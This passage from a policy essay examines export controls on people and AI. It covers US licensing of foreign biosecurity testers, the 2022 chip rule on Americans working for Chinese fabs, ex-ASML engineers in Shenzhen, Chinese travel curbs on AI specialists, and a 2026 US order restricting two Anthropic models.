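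Two sets of U.S. export controls can apply, according to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025). The Commerce Department controls unpublished information on how to produce listed pathogens and toxins, but often requires no licence to share it with citizens of the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials. The State Department controls information about biological agents designed or modified for military use. Its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia cover some other military technology, but not this information. A conversation with a British tester about how a model might help to weaponise anthrax could therefore need a licence.

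A first licence from either department can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. Companies waiting for a licence can delay the model, test it without foreigners or risk breaking the law. Commerce rules also forbid Americans to do anything they know may assist the development of biological weapons anywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule should not apply to honest safety tests, but want the department to confirm this.

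They warn that the rules may be increasing the risk of biological weapons. The argument is plausible, but they name no company that dropped a test or missed a danger because of a licence. Their best evidence is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which called export controls a roadblock to safety testing and asked for a general authorisation. OpenAI has first-hand experience of the problem, but it also benefits from lighter regulation. Both departments can issue licences that last several years, so a company that plans ahead may face the long wait only once for each expert. The rules also give companies a reason to test, since releasing a public model that reveals controlled information to a foreign user could breach them.

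Bloomfield and colleagues propose exemptions for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records for government audits. The exemptions might cover only foreigners from low-risk countries. If so, a Chinese virologist who had passed the FBI's check and worked with live anthrax in Maryland would probably still need a licence to read the test results.

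## The 2022 American ban on helping Chinese chipmakers

On 7 October 2022 the U.S. Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The same rule required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese chip factories, even if the work involved only foreign equipment. Americans already needed permission to help foreign nuclear programmes under Part 810, or to support weapons of mass destruction anywhere, but the new rule applied to a large commercial industry in which they had worked legally for years. *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022) therefore slightly overstated the change in calling it the first time that export controls on China had extended to people.

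### Which work needed a licence

The restriction on people is in section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations. An earlier version required US persons to get a licence before supporting nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, but generally only if they knew what their work was for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the new rule, argued that China had mixed its civilian and military industries so thoroughly that Americans often could not know what their work was for. The bureau therefore notified all US persons that helping to make advanced chips in China could support weapons programmes and so needed a licence. This was in effect a public version of the is-informed letter, in which the bureau tells one firm that it needs a licence for a named item.

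The rule applied to factories in China that made any of the following:

- logic chips, which do calculations, with features of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or smaller, or with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat;
- NAND flash memory, which stores files, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, of the 18-nanometre generation or smaller.

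A US person needed a licence to deliver equipment or materials to such a factory, to facilitate the delivery, or to service the equipment afterwards. These provisions covered goods that were "not subject to" the American regulations, usually because a foreign company had made them without much American content or technology. Another section of the rule already stopped anyone from sending American tools to these factories without a licence. But a factory could replace an American machine with a Japanese one, and without these provisions an American could have sold, installed or repaired it. Washington could regulate the American's work even though it had no authority over the Japanese machine.

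Many of these factories had only a weak connection to weapons. Officials pointed out that faster chips help simulate nuclear explosions and missile flights, but the rule also applied to a plant that made only memory for phones. Officials needed the connection because the Export Control Reform Act directed the department to control Americans' activities only for a short list of purposes, mainly weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. A rule against helping foreign AI laboratories would face the same difficulty unless Congress widened the list or officials again tied the work to weapons.

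An American who could not tell whether a factory was advanced still needed a licence to supply or service most kinds of chipmaking equipment there. Officials would normally refuse applications, but they would judge case by case those for factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or a friendly country. They expected only five extra applications a year from the clause on deliveries, and 50 from the newly listed equipment. Most applicants could expect a refusal, so the number of applications is a poor measure of how many people stopped work.

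The rule restricted Chinese engineers in the United States much less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) explained that the new regional-stability controls on chips and tools did not apply to deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the country. Under the rule's remaining anti-terrorism controls, an American company needed a licence to show the newly listed technology to an Iranian, North Korean or Syrian employee, but not to a Chinese one. Officials noted that even an Iranian employee who had lawfully received technology before the rule would still know it, so the company did not need a new licence for that technology.

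### One repair in Shanghai

Suppose an American citizen living in Shanghai works for a Japanese toolmaker. A Chinese-owned factory that makes 14-nanometre logic chips asks her to replace a pump in a Japanese machine that has no American content.

Her passport makes her a US person wherever she lives, the factory's chips are advanced enough for the rule to apply, and replacing a pump counts as servicing. So from 12 October 2022 she needed a licence, which she would probably not get. Her Japanese colleague in Osaka needed no American licence and could fly to Shanghai immediately. The factory might lose a few days of production, and the toolmaker would have a reason to hire fewer Americans for its Chinese business.

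If she worked for the Chinese factory itself, her departure could do more damage, because she might know the quirks of every machine on the production line and the factory could not borrow a replacement from Osaka. She would also lose her whole job rather than one customer.

### Employers react before officials explain

The restriction on people took effect five days after the department announced it. That day ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, told its staff in the United States to stop all dealings with Chinese customers, Gordon reports. The order included foreigners posted there, who also count as US persons. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American employees to stop work on research projects immediately. Gordon also mentions reports that the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials were pulling staff out of China,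 but cites only a Twitter post by the economist Hao Hong.

Press reports soon gave two figures for the number of people at risk. Nikkei Asia wrote that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals with American citizenship. According to Jeong's *What about US export controls... "At least 43 Americans hold executive positions"*, The Wall Street Journal went through the filings and websites of 16 Chinese chip companies and found 43 Americans in senior posts, most of them chief executives, vice presidents or similar. The Journal's figure is more solid because reporters counted named people, but it leaves out ordinary engineers and companies that publish little. Neither figure measures departures, and no reliable count of them seems to exist.

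Cao's *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* reports that several of the executives had worked in the American chip industry and become US citizens before returning to China. They could keep their jobs by giving up their American citizenship, but Pandaily's *Chinese-American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges Amid Restrictions from U.S* notes that many had families and property in the United States. At least one prominent executive eventually changed nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese. In such a case, the United States loses a citizen because of the ban, but the Chinese company still has his skills.

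Commerce published its first clarification on 28 October, 16 days after the restriction took effect. It said the restriction applied to people who authorised a delivery, carried it out or serviced the equipment. It did not apply to administrative staff who arranged shipping or prepared financial documents for a decision somebody else had made, unless there was evidence that they knew of a violation. Each building counted as a separate factory, so an American could work on older chips in one building while the company made advanced ones next door. If both production lines were in the same building, the restriction covered the whole building. ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts*, a note by export lawyers, said it would have been useful to know about the exemption for office staff on 7 October, when the rule was announced.

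Companies had stopped some work that the rule allowed. In its October 2023 revision, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it regretted this. An employer who is unsure what such a rule allows has a strong reason to stop too much work, since continuing could break the law and the employer would lose only a customer or an employee's time by stopping.

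In January 2023 Commerce extended the restriction to Macau, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023). The October revision extended it to other countries under American arms embargoes, but let Americans resume most of the restricted activities if they worked for companies headquartered in the United States or in a listed group of friendly countries. This exemption did not apply if a company from China or another embargoed country owned a majority of their employer. Officials later said they wanted to end discrimination against Americans employed by allied firms, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024). The exemption covered only individuals, so an American toolmaker could not use it for its own shipments.

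The table shows how the rules apply to the repair in Shanghai if the machine is not one of the most advanced types. Americans needed a licence to service those types anywhere in China.

| Who does what | Licence needed under the 2022 rule? | After the October 2023 revision? |
|---|---|---|
| American at the Japanese toolmaker replaces the pump | Yes, with refusal likely | No |
| American employed by the Chinese factory replaces it | Yes, with refusal likely | Yes |
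| American at the toolmaker replaces a pump in a South Korean company's factory in China | Yes, judged case by case | No |
| American office worker sends the invoice | No | No |
| American replaces a pump in a separate building that makes only 28-nanometre chips | No | No |
| Japanese colleague who lives in Osaka replaces the pump | No | No |

The exemption did not help the American executives of Chinese companies. Officials told them that an American manager needed a licence if her oversight included decisions to ship restricted items. Officials would judge each case by what the manager knew or should have known, and they warned that deliberately avoiding knowledge of such decisions could itself be a violation. An American could comply by staying out of restricted business altogether. A finance director can do that, but a chief executive hardly can, because her job includes decisions about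 equipment for the company's most advanced factory.

### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

The rule did not apply to a Chinese citizen who lived in the Netherlands and worked for ASML there. ASML is the only company that sells machines for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $250 million. The United States began pressing the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China in 2018, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer there.

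In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret state project in Shenzhen had built a prototype. Two people with knowledge of the project said a team of former ASML engineers had completed the prototype early that year by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Both sources thought the work would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

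In 2019, three years before the American rule, China began a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad. It offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home, according to government documents that Reuters reviewed. Recently retired engineers born in China were prime targets because they still knew the technology but had fewer professional ties. Two Chinese employees still at ASML in the Netherlands said recruiters from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that coordinates much of the project, had approached them since at least 2020. Other people familiar with the recruitment said some naturalised citizens of other countries had received Chinese passports while keeping their new nationality, although China officially forbids dual nationality.

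One veteran received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues, who were also using aliases. The project told recruits that nobody outside must know what they were building or even that they were there. This secrecy probably also makes it harder for ASML or a foreign government to find out who has joined.

The laboratory also tries to pass on the veterans' skills. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines while a camera above each desk films their work, and those who succeed get a bonus. The films may preserve some of this tacit knowledge.

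By December 2025 the prototype could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. It filled almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The engineers had tried to match ASML's dimensions and failed, so they made it larger to get more power. The optical system was their main difficulty. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss, a German company that takes months to make them, so even an engineer who knows ASML's machine well may have little idea how to make the mirrors. Chinese institutes are developing substitutes, and the project has also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer.

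The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If the Chinese team succeeds by 2030, it will have taken about five years from its own prototype. This comparison overstates the Chinese team's speed, however, because the two prototypes may not be equally advanced, and making a chip on a test machine is much easier than making millions at a profit. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the progress would be meaningful if the light source was powerful and reliable and did not cause too much contamination. Reuters did not establish whether the light source meets these conditions.

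This account also rests largely on anonymous sources. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not comment, and nobody outside the project has publicly examined the machine. The recruitment story is better supported than the technical claims, because a second person independently confirmed the false identities and government documents describe the bonuses. ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. The prototype produces light but has not made chips, so it does not prove him wrong, although the project is further along than many analysts expected.

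Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a China watcher who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. It is not obvious what they should have done. A retired engineer may legally move to Shenzhen, and ASML says it cannot control where former employees work. Its confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce abroad, and European privacy law limits how far it can track people who leave. In 2019 ASML won $845 million in court from a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and continues to work in Beijing with state support. The Dutch government is now preparing to require personnel screening at institutions with sensitive technology. As in Khan's case half a century earlier, such screening would have to identify a person's intentions while he is still a trusted employee.

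In the 2023 revision, American officials warned that they could add foreign people or companies that did restricted work to the Entity List, which requires others to get a licence before sending them American goods. The threat could worry a company that buys American equipment, but it means little to a retired engineer who works under an alias and lives on a Chinese state salary.

### Laws in Taiwan and South Korea

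Taiwan and South Korea have more reason than almost anyone to worry about engineers leaving for China, because they are home to the world's largest chipmakers. In 2019 the Taiwanese magazine Business Weekly estimated that more than 3,000 of Taiwan's chip engineers had moved to China.

Taiwan puts much of the burden on recruiters. A Chinese company needs permission to do business on the island, including to hire. In 2022 the legislature raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from one year to three. It also created a crime of economic espionage, with sentences of five to twelve years for people who obtain or disclose the most important technologies on behalf of China or another hostile power. People who work on those technologies with substantial government funding need approval to travel to China, both during the job and for up to three years after they leave it. An engineer without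 such funding can still accept a job in Shanghai, as long as he does not take trade secrets with him.

A Chinese company that wants Taiwanese engineers therefore has a reason to hide who it is. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies suspected of illegal recruitment, after searching 34 locations and questioning 90 people. It accused SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, of using a Samoan company as cover. The bureau had opened more than 100 such cases since it set up a special team at the end of 2020.

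South Korea concentrates on controlling the technology and on contracts with specialists. Companies need the government's approval to export certain "national core technologies", and someone who leaks one abroad faces at least three years in prison. Under a law that took effect in August 2022, a company in a strategic industry can designate key specialists and sign agreements with them that limit their later work for foreign competitors. The company can also ask the government for information about their travel. These agreements give specialists some say, and perhaps payment, but those who need their current jobs may feel unable to refuse.

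South Korean police counted 27 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2024, 20 of them involving China. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese company he had joined. The Taiwanese and South Korean figures are not comparable, because Taiwan's cover suspected illegal recruitment and South Korea's cover leaks. Neither measures how many engineers stayed in their home country because of the law, and a rise in cases could mean more offences or more police work.

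The American rule is broader than either of these in one respect, because it forbids work for an advanced Chinese factory even if the engineer reveals no secrets. But it applied to relatively few of the people China most wanted. A Dutch version of Taiwan's three-year travel rule would have fit the recent retirees in Shenzhen better. It could have deterred those who hoped to return to the Netherlands, but not those ready to settle in China for good.

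### Project Raven

The United States has adopted a limit of this kind for its own former spies. In Project Raven, which a Reuters investigation exposed in 2019, former American intelligence staff helped the United Arab Emirates hack the phones and computers of activists, journalists and rival governments. The Emirates had hired them for their experience at the National Security Agency. In 2021 three of the participants agreed to pay a total of nearly $1.7 million to avoid prosecution for hacking and export offences, and accepted a lifetime ban on American security clearances.

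Congress responded in 2022 by barring people who leave certain sensitive intelligence posts from working for any foreign government for 30 months without a waiver, and from ever working for a few countries, including China and Russia. This is easier to justify than the chip rule, since it applies to people who chose secret government work. An intelligence agency also knows who its former employees are, whereas the Commerce Department had no list of Americans in Chinese chip factories. But the government still has to find out whom a former employee works for, and the Emirati project had operated through private companies.

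### How much the ban slowed China

Three of Reuters' sources said that export restrictions had for years slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency in chips and constrained Huawei's production of advanced ones. The sources did not distinguish between restrictions on equipment and restrictions on people. The two sets of controls took effect within days of each other and applied to many of the same factories. A plant that lost its American service engineers in October 2022 usually lost access to American spare parts and new machines in the same month.

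Export controls on goods can also stop people from working. A company that supplied China with parts and technology for machines that grow silicon crystals told the Commerce Department that its engineering team had been advised to cease all operations. The cause was the control on goods, not the ban on people in section 744.6. Researchers who attributed every engineer's work stoppage that autumn to the ban would greatly overstate its effect.

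The ban on people could have a separate effect when Americans serviced foreign machines and when they worked for Chinese companies. Foreign toolmakers could send non-Americans to do the servicing instead, and Commerce dropped most of that restriction after a year. The ban on working for Chinese companies probably mattered more, because losing several senior people at once can delay a company's projects even if it eventually finds good replacements. But some executives could keep their posts by changing nationality, and the rest had already worked alongside Chinese colleagues for years.

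A fair test would compare factories that had similar equipment but different numbers of American staff before October 2022, and track how many usable chips each produced. Chinese companies keep these figures secret, and nobody has published such a comparison. The ban probably caused months of disruption at the companies that relied most on Americans, while the equipment controls caused most of the longer delay. The Shenzhen project fits this view, since it had former ASML staff and six years of state effort but was still short of the mirrors that Western companies would not sell it.

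## China's travel restrictions on AI researchers

China's leading AI specialists now have less freedom to travel than the retired ASML engineers who left the Netherlands for Shenzhen. In early 2025 Chinese officials reportedly advised the specialists to avoid the United States. By September 2026 some of them, and some of their spouses and children, reportedly needed permission for any foreign trip. A new regulation also lets the government stop people who break technology-export rules from leaving the country.

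### From advice to permission

For years, China has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, as well as their families. State-owned companies commonly hold the passports of their senior executives and Communist Party officials. But most of China's best AI developers work for private companies, such as Alibaba, an e-commerce group, and DeepSeek, whose cheap models drew worldwide attention in early 2025.

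The Wall Street Journal reported the first known restrictions at the end of February 2025, citing unnamed people. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports that officials were discouraging executives in AI and other sensitive industries from visiting the United States or its allies unless absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. One founder of a large AI start-up had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, though he may have had other reasons. According to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, the instructions went out in Beijing, Shanghai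 and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, but did not amount to a ban.

Insiders said DeepSeek employees working on AI models had to hand in their passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that it was unclear how many of the company's roughly 130 employees this affected, and whether the company or the government had ordered it.

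In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at private firms to get approval before travelling abroad. Its unnamed sources, quoted in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, said officials select people by their importance to the country rather than by seniority or employer. Those selected include founders, researchers and executives. A young researcher who solves a hard training problem could therefore need permission for a holiday in Thailand while her company's head of sales does not. The sources did not say which office gives approval or how many people need it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

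On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Unnamed sources in Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* said officials had already notified several people and planned to add more over time. The sources did not know whether the rule would apply to the family of everyone on the list.

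### The regulation on leaving China

Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on 31 July that Premier Li Qiang had signed the regulation, which is public and took effect on 15 September. Much of its text deals with false travel documents, safety warnings and visa agents. Under one paragraph of Article 4, the Commerce Ministry or another central government department may forbid citizens to leave the country if they violate rules on export control or on importing and exporting technology "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security" (可能危害国家产业安全、技术安全). Both the translation and the Chinese wording appear in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

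Officials must find a violation but need only show that it might do harm. Article 4 also allows bans of six months to three years for document fraud, illegal border crossing and offences abroad against national security. It sets no time limit on bans for technology violations, although some press reports describe all the bans as lasting months or years.

The department that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. The department can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily apply that exception to a suspected technology leak, so an engineer might first hear of the ban at the airport.

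Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say that the authorities cannot use the regulation to stop someone merely because of her occupation or employer. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by the Japanese export-control organisation CISTEC, interprets the regulation more broadly, as a clear basis for barring people who may threaten national security even if they have broken no specific export rule. The lawyers' reading fits the technology paragraph better, because that paragraph applies only when there has been a violation. But China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already lets central departments bar citizens who they believe may endanger national security, so the narrower reading gives an engineer little protection.

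Song and Guan also say the regulation creates no new general duty to get approval before travelling. The list that Bloomberg described must therefore rest on another authority, which the government has not published.

| | Approval before travel | Exit ban for a technology violation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can face it | Specialists whom officials consider critical, and some of their families | Any Chinese citizen |
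| Why | The importance of the specialist's work | A breach of the rules that may endanger industrial or technological security |
| Who decides | "Relevant authorities", not publicly identified | The Commerce Ministry or another central department |
| How long it lasts | Unknown | No limit in the regulation |
| Evidence | Unnamed sources | Published law |

By 6 November, Hamamoto had found no detailed rules for applying the technology paragraph and no reported case of its use (*China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, 2026). Hamamoto writes for a company that sells export-compliance software, and a secret ban might never reach the press, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that officials have not used the paragraph. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said that only actual cases would show outsiders how China applies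 its wide powers (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

More AI work may soon fall under the export rules that can lead to a travel ban. On 16 October China proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights, private source code and training techniques of the most advanced models. The draft covers models with at least two trillion parameters, models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, and models in the world's top ten on any of several measures. While officials consider comments on the draft, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies. Technology that is already public would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control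 over key tech* (2026).

Suppose an engineer in Beijing explains an unpublished training method for such a model to a company in Singapore. If the draft becomes law, officials could treat the conversation as an unlicensed export and bar her from leaving again once she returns to China. The draft does not mention exit bans, but the two rules together would allow this. Song and Guan already advise companies to consider whether talking to people abroad could count as a transfer of controlled technology.

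### The Manus founders

In 2025 a Chinese start-up launched Manus, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human input). The company then moved its operations to Singapore, cut its staff in China to a core technical team and stopped serving Chinese customers, according to media reports cited in Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. On 29 December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced it was buying Manus. Reuters put the price at about $2 billion, though the companies did not disclose the final terms.

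Chinese authorities began to investigate the sale. In March 2026, as CISTEC notes, the press reported that they had barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China. The Financial Times reported that the ban covered two of the co-founders. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, publicly announced that a security review had prohibited the foreign investment, and told the parties to unwind it.

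Meta had already started integrating Manus's team and technology with its own. By June, it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind the product down, while the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again, under its founding team.

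Manus has since raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital and Tencent, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*. Bloomberg had reported that the round might value the company at $4 billion, twice what Meta agreed to pay. Manus is hiring for 11 positions and building products for the Chinese market it had abandoned. The founders may end up richer than if the sale had gone through, but they lost the freedom to sell their company and to leave the country. It is unclear whether they can travel now.

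Beijing got what it wanted, though the exit ban may not have been decisive, since Meta could hardly ignore the order to cancel the sale. The ban gave the government power over two people whose company had moved out of China. The government could stop them only because they were in China at the time, so other founders who move abroad now have a reason not to visit. The October draft would make moving a company abroad less useful because, according to ChinaTalk, selling a company like Manus to a foreign owner would need an export licence even if the company had moved its registration abroad.

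### Leaks, arrests and American salaries

According to the Journal's sources in 2025, officials feared that AI experts abroad would reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also worried that a foreign government might arrest an executive to use as a bargaining chip, which they believed had happened when Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in 2018 at Washington's request. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* also lists staff poaching among the reported concerns. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the restrictions were unsurprising given that American companies were offering salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

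The danger of arrest could justify a warning about travel to the United States and countries that might extradite people there, but it is a poor reason to require approval for every destination. The fear of leaks is a better reason to review trips, because officials can refuse a meeting with a foreign competitor or brief the traveller first. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models but usually keep the training data and code private, so their engineers still have secrets to reveal. However, reviewing trips does not stop an engineer from deliberately revealing those secrets by video call from Beijing.

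The restrictions are best explained as a way to prevent poaching. An engineer usually has to leave China to work for an American laboratory, and the government can stop her from leaving without matching the laboratory's offer. Preventing poaching would also explain the rule for families, because an engineer is less likely to emigrate if her husband and children cannot come with her. Preventing leaks would not explain why the rule covers children, who have no training methods to leak. Bloomberg's sources did not give poaching as the reason for the family rule. They said the restrictions were meant to keep know-how and information from reaching the United States.

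### Will engineers leave sooner?

The Straits Times warned in May that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff, and might push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Officials become more likely to restrict an engineer's travel as her work improves, which gives her a reason to leave before anyone considers her important.

The travel restrictions give Chinese researchers who are already abroad a reason to stay there. Walsh quipped that returns to China now seem to be "one way journeys". Such returns have been valuable to China. Few of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed went back, but one who did was Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot. If the restrictions deter a few people like him from returning, China could lose more than it gains from keeping engineers who would otherwise have left.

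The evidence cannot yet show which effect is larger. The latest count of NeurIPS authors covers the 2025 conference, which took place before Bloomberg reported the approval requirement. Later counts will be hard to interpret because American visa rules and Chinese pay are also changing, and the list may cover too few people to affect the totals. A more informative study would follow students and junior researchers in AI and compare them with those in a field where foreign employers also pay well but China does not restrict travel. Manus's 11 vacancies show that one company is still expanding, but not whether the best candidates want to work there.

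### The right to leave

Under the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has the right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, makes this right binding on the countries that ratify it. Those countries may restrict it only by law and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not bound in the same way as countries that have.

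The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in 1999 that restrictions must be proportionate and no stricter than their purpose requires. It said a state fails this test if it stops someone from leaving merely because she holds state secrets. An engineer who cannot travel because of what she knows is in much the same position, and her knowledge may be only a company's commercial secret. The rule for families is even harder to defend, because it restricts people who may know nothing sensitive.

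The September regulation comes closer to the committee's standard. It is public, requires a violation before a ban, and normally gives the person reasons and a way to challenge the decision. But it doesn't define "technological security" or limit how long a ban can last. The approval system has no published criteria. How much it restricts people depends on how often officials refuse permission and how long they take to decide, but they have published neither figure.

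A government could protect AI secrets with much lighter travel restrictions than China's. Taiwan's rule, for example, covers only trips to China and expires some time after a person leaves the sensitive work. AI methods go out of date faster than the rocketry Qian Xuesen knew in 1950, so a travel restriction lasting a year or less might protect most of what an engineer could reveal.

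## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

China's travel rules restrict people who can build advanced AI, whereas the United States restricted who could use it in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a Californian AI company, to withhold its two newest models from all foreigners, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for every customer.

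### The 2025 rule on model weights

The US government's first attempt to control models covered only their weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a law firm, this requirement applied to models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, a threshold that also appears in China's draft of October 2026. The rule didn't cover open-weight models. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send weights to most of the world without applying for a licence, but not to countries under an American arms embargo.

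A laboratory in California could therefore have copied such a model to a data centre in London without a licence, but would have needed one to copy it to Shanghai. The weights control did not apply to a customer in Shanghai who sent questions to the model in California, because she would have received answers, not weights.

Companies never had to comply with the rule's licence requirements. On 13 May 2025, two days before they were due to take effect, the bureau began to withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule was not formally repealed until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). So in June 2026 the regulations still contained a control on model weights that nobody enforced, and the Commerce Department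 relied on other powers.

### A letter on a Friday evening

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were good enough to release its Mythos model publicly, and let only a handful of organisations use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June the company released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against helping with hacking or sensitive biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only approved partners could use it.

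At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and Business Standard carried its report. Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts the deadline at 90 minutes.

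The order was an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. Just Security notes that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines to China. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

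Lutnick cited two legal powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the department may set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the export regulations, it may require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis to worry about foreign spies. But the firm's lawyers knew of no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner in every country.

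Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Did Anthropic's foreign staff need a licence? |
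|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Approved partners | No |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Yes, for both models |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Some American organisations | Only for Fable 5 |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved partners | No |

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Knowing their location would not have been enough, because the order treated a Canadian living in Boston as a foreign person if they had a work visa but not if they had permanent residence. Read literally, Lutnick's wording also required a licence for an American citizen to use the models from Paris, since it covered exports to any destination as well as to any foreigner.

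Many people also use a model without an account with its developer. Suppose a software company in Ohio sells an accounting program that uses Fable 5 to check invoices. The program sends each request under the company's account, so Anthropic doesn't know who uploaded an invoice or what their nationality is. To comply, the software company would have to ask its customers for their employees' nationalities. Mondaq, which publishes notes by law firms, warned that some systems send work to a model automatically, so a business might not know that its foreign employees were using it.

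The order took effect at once and carried criminal penalties, so the safe course was to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic's older models remained available. ASML had been similarly cautious in October 2022, when it told its American staff to stop all dealings with Chinese customers. With more time, Anthropic might have restored access for Americans who proved their citizenship, starting with companies that could vouch for everyone on an account.

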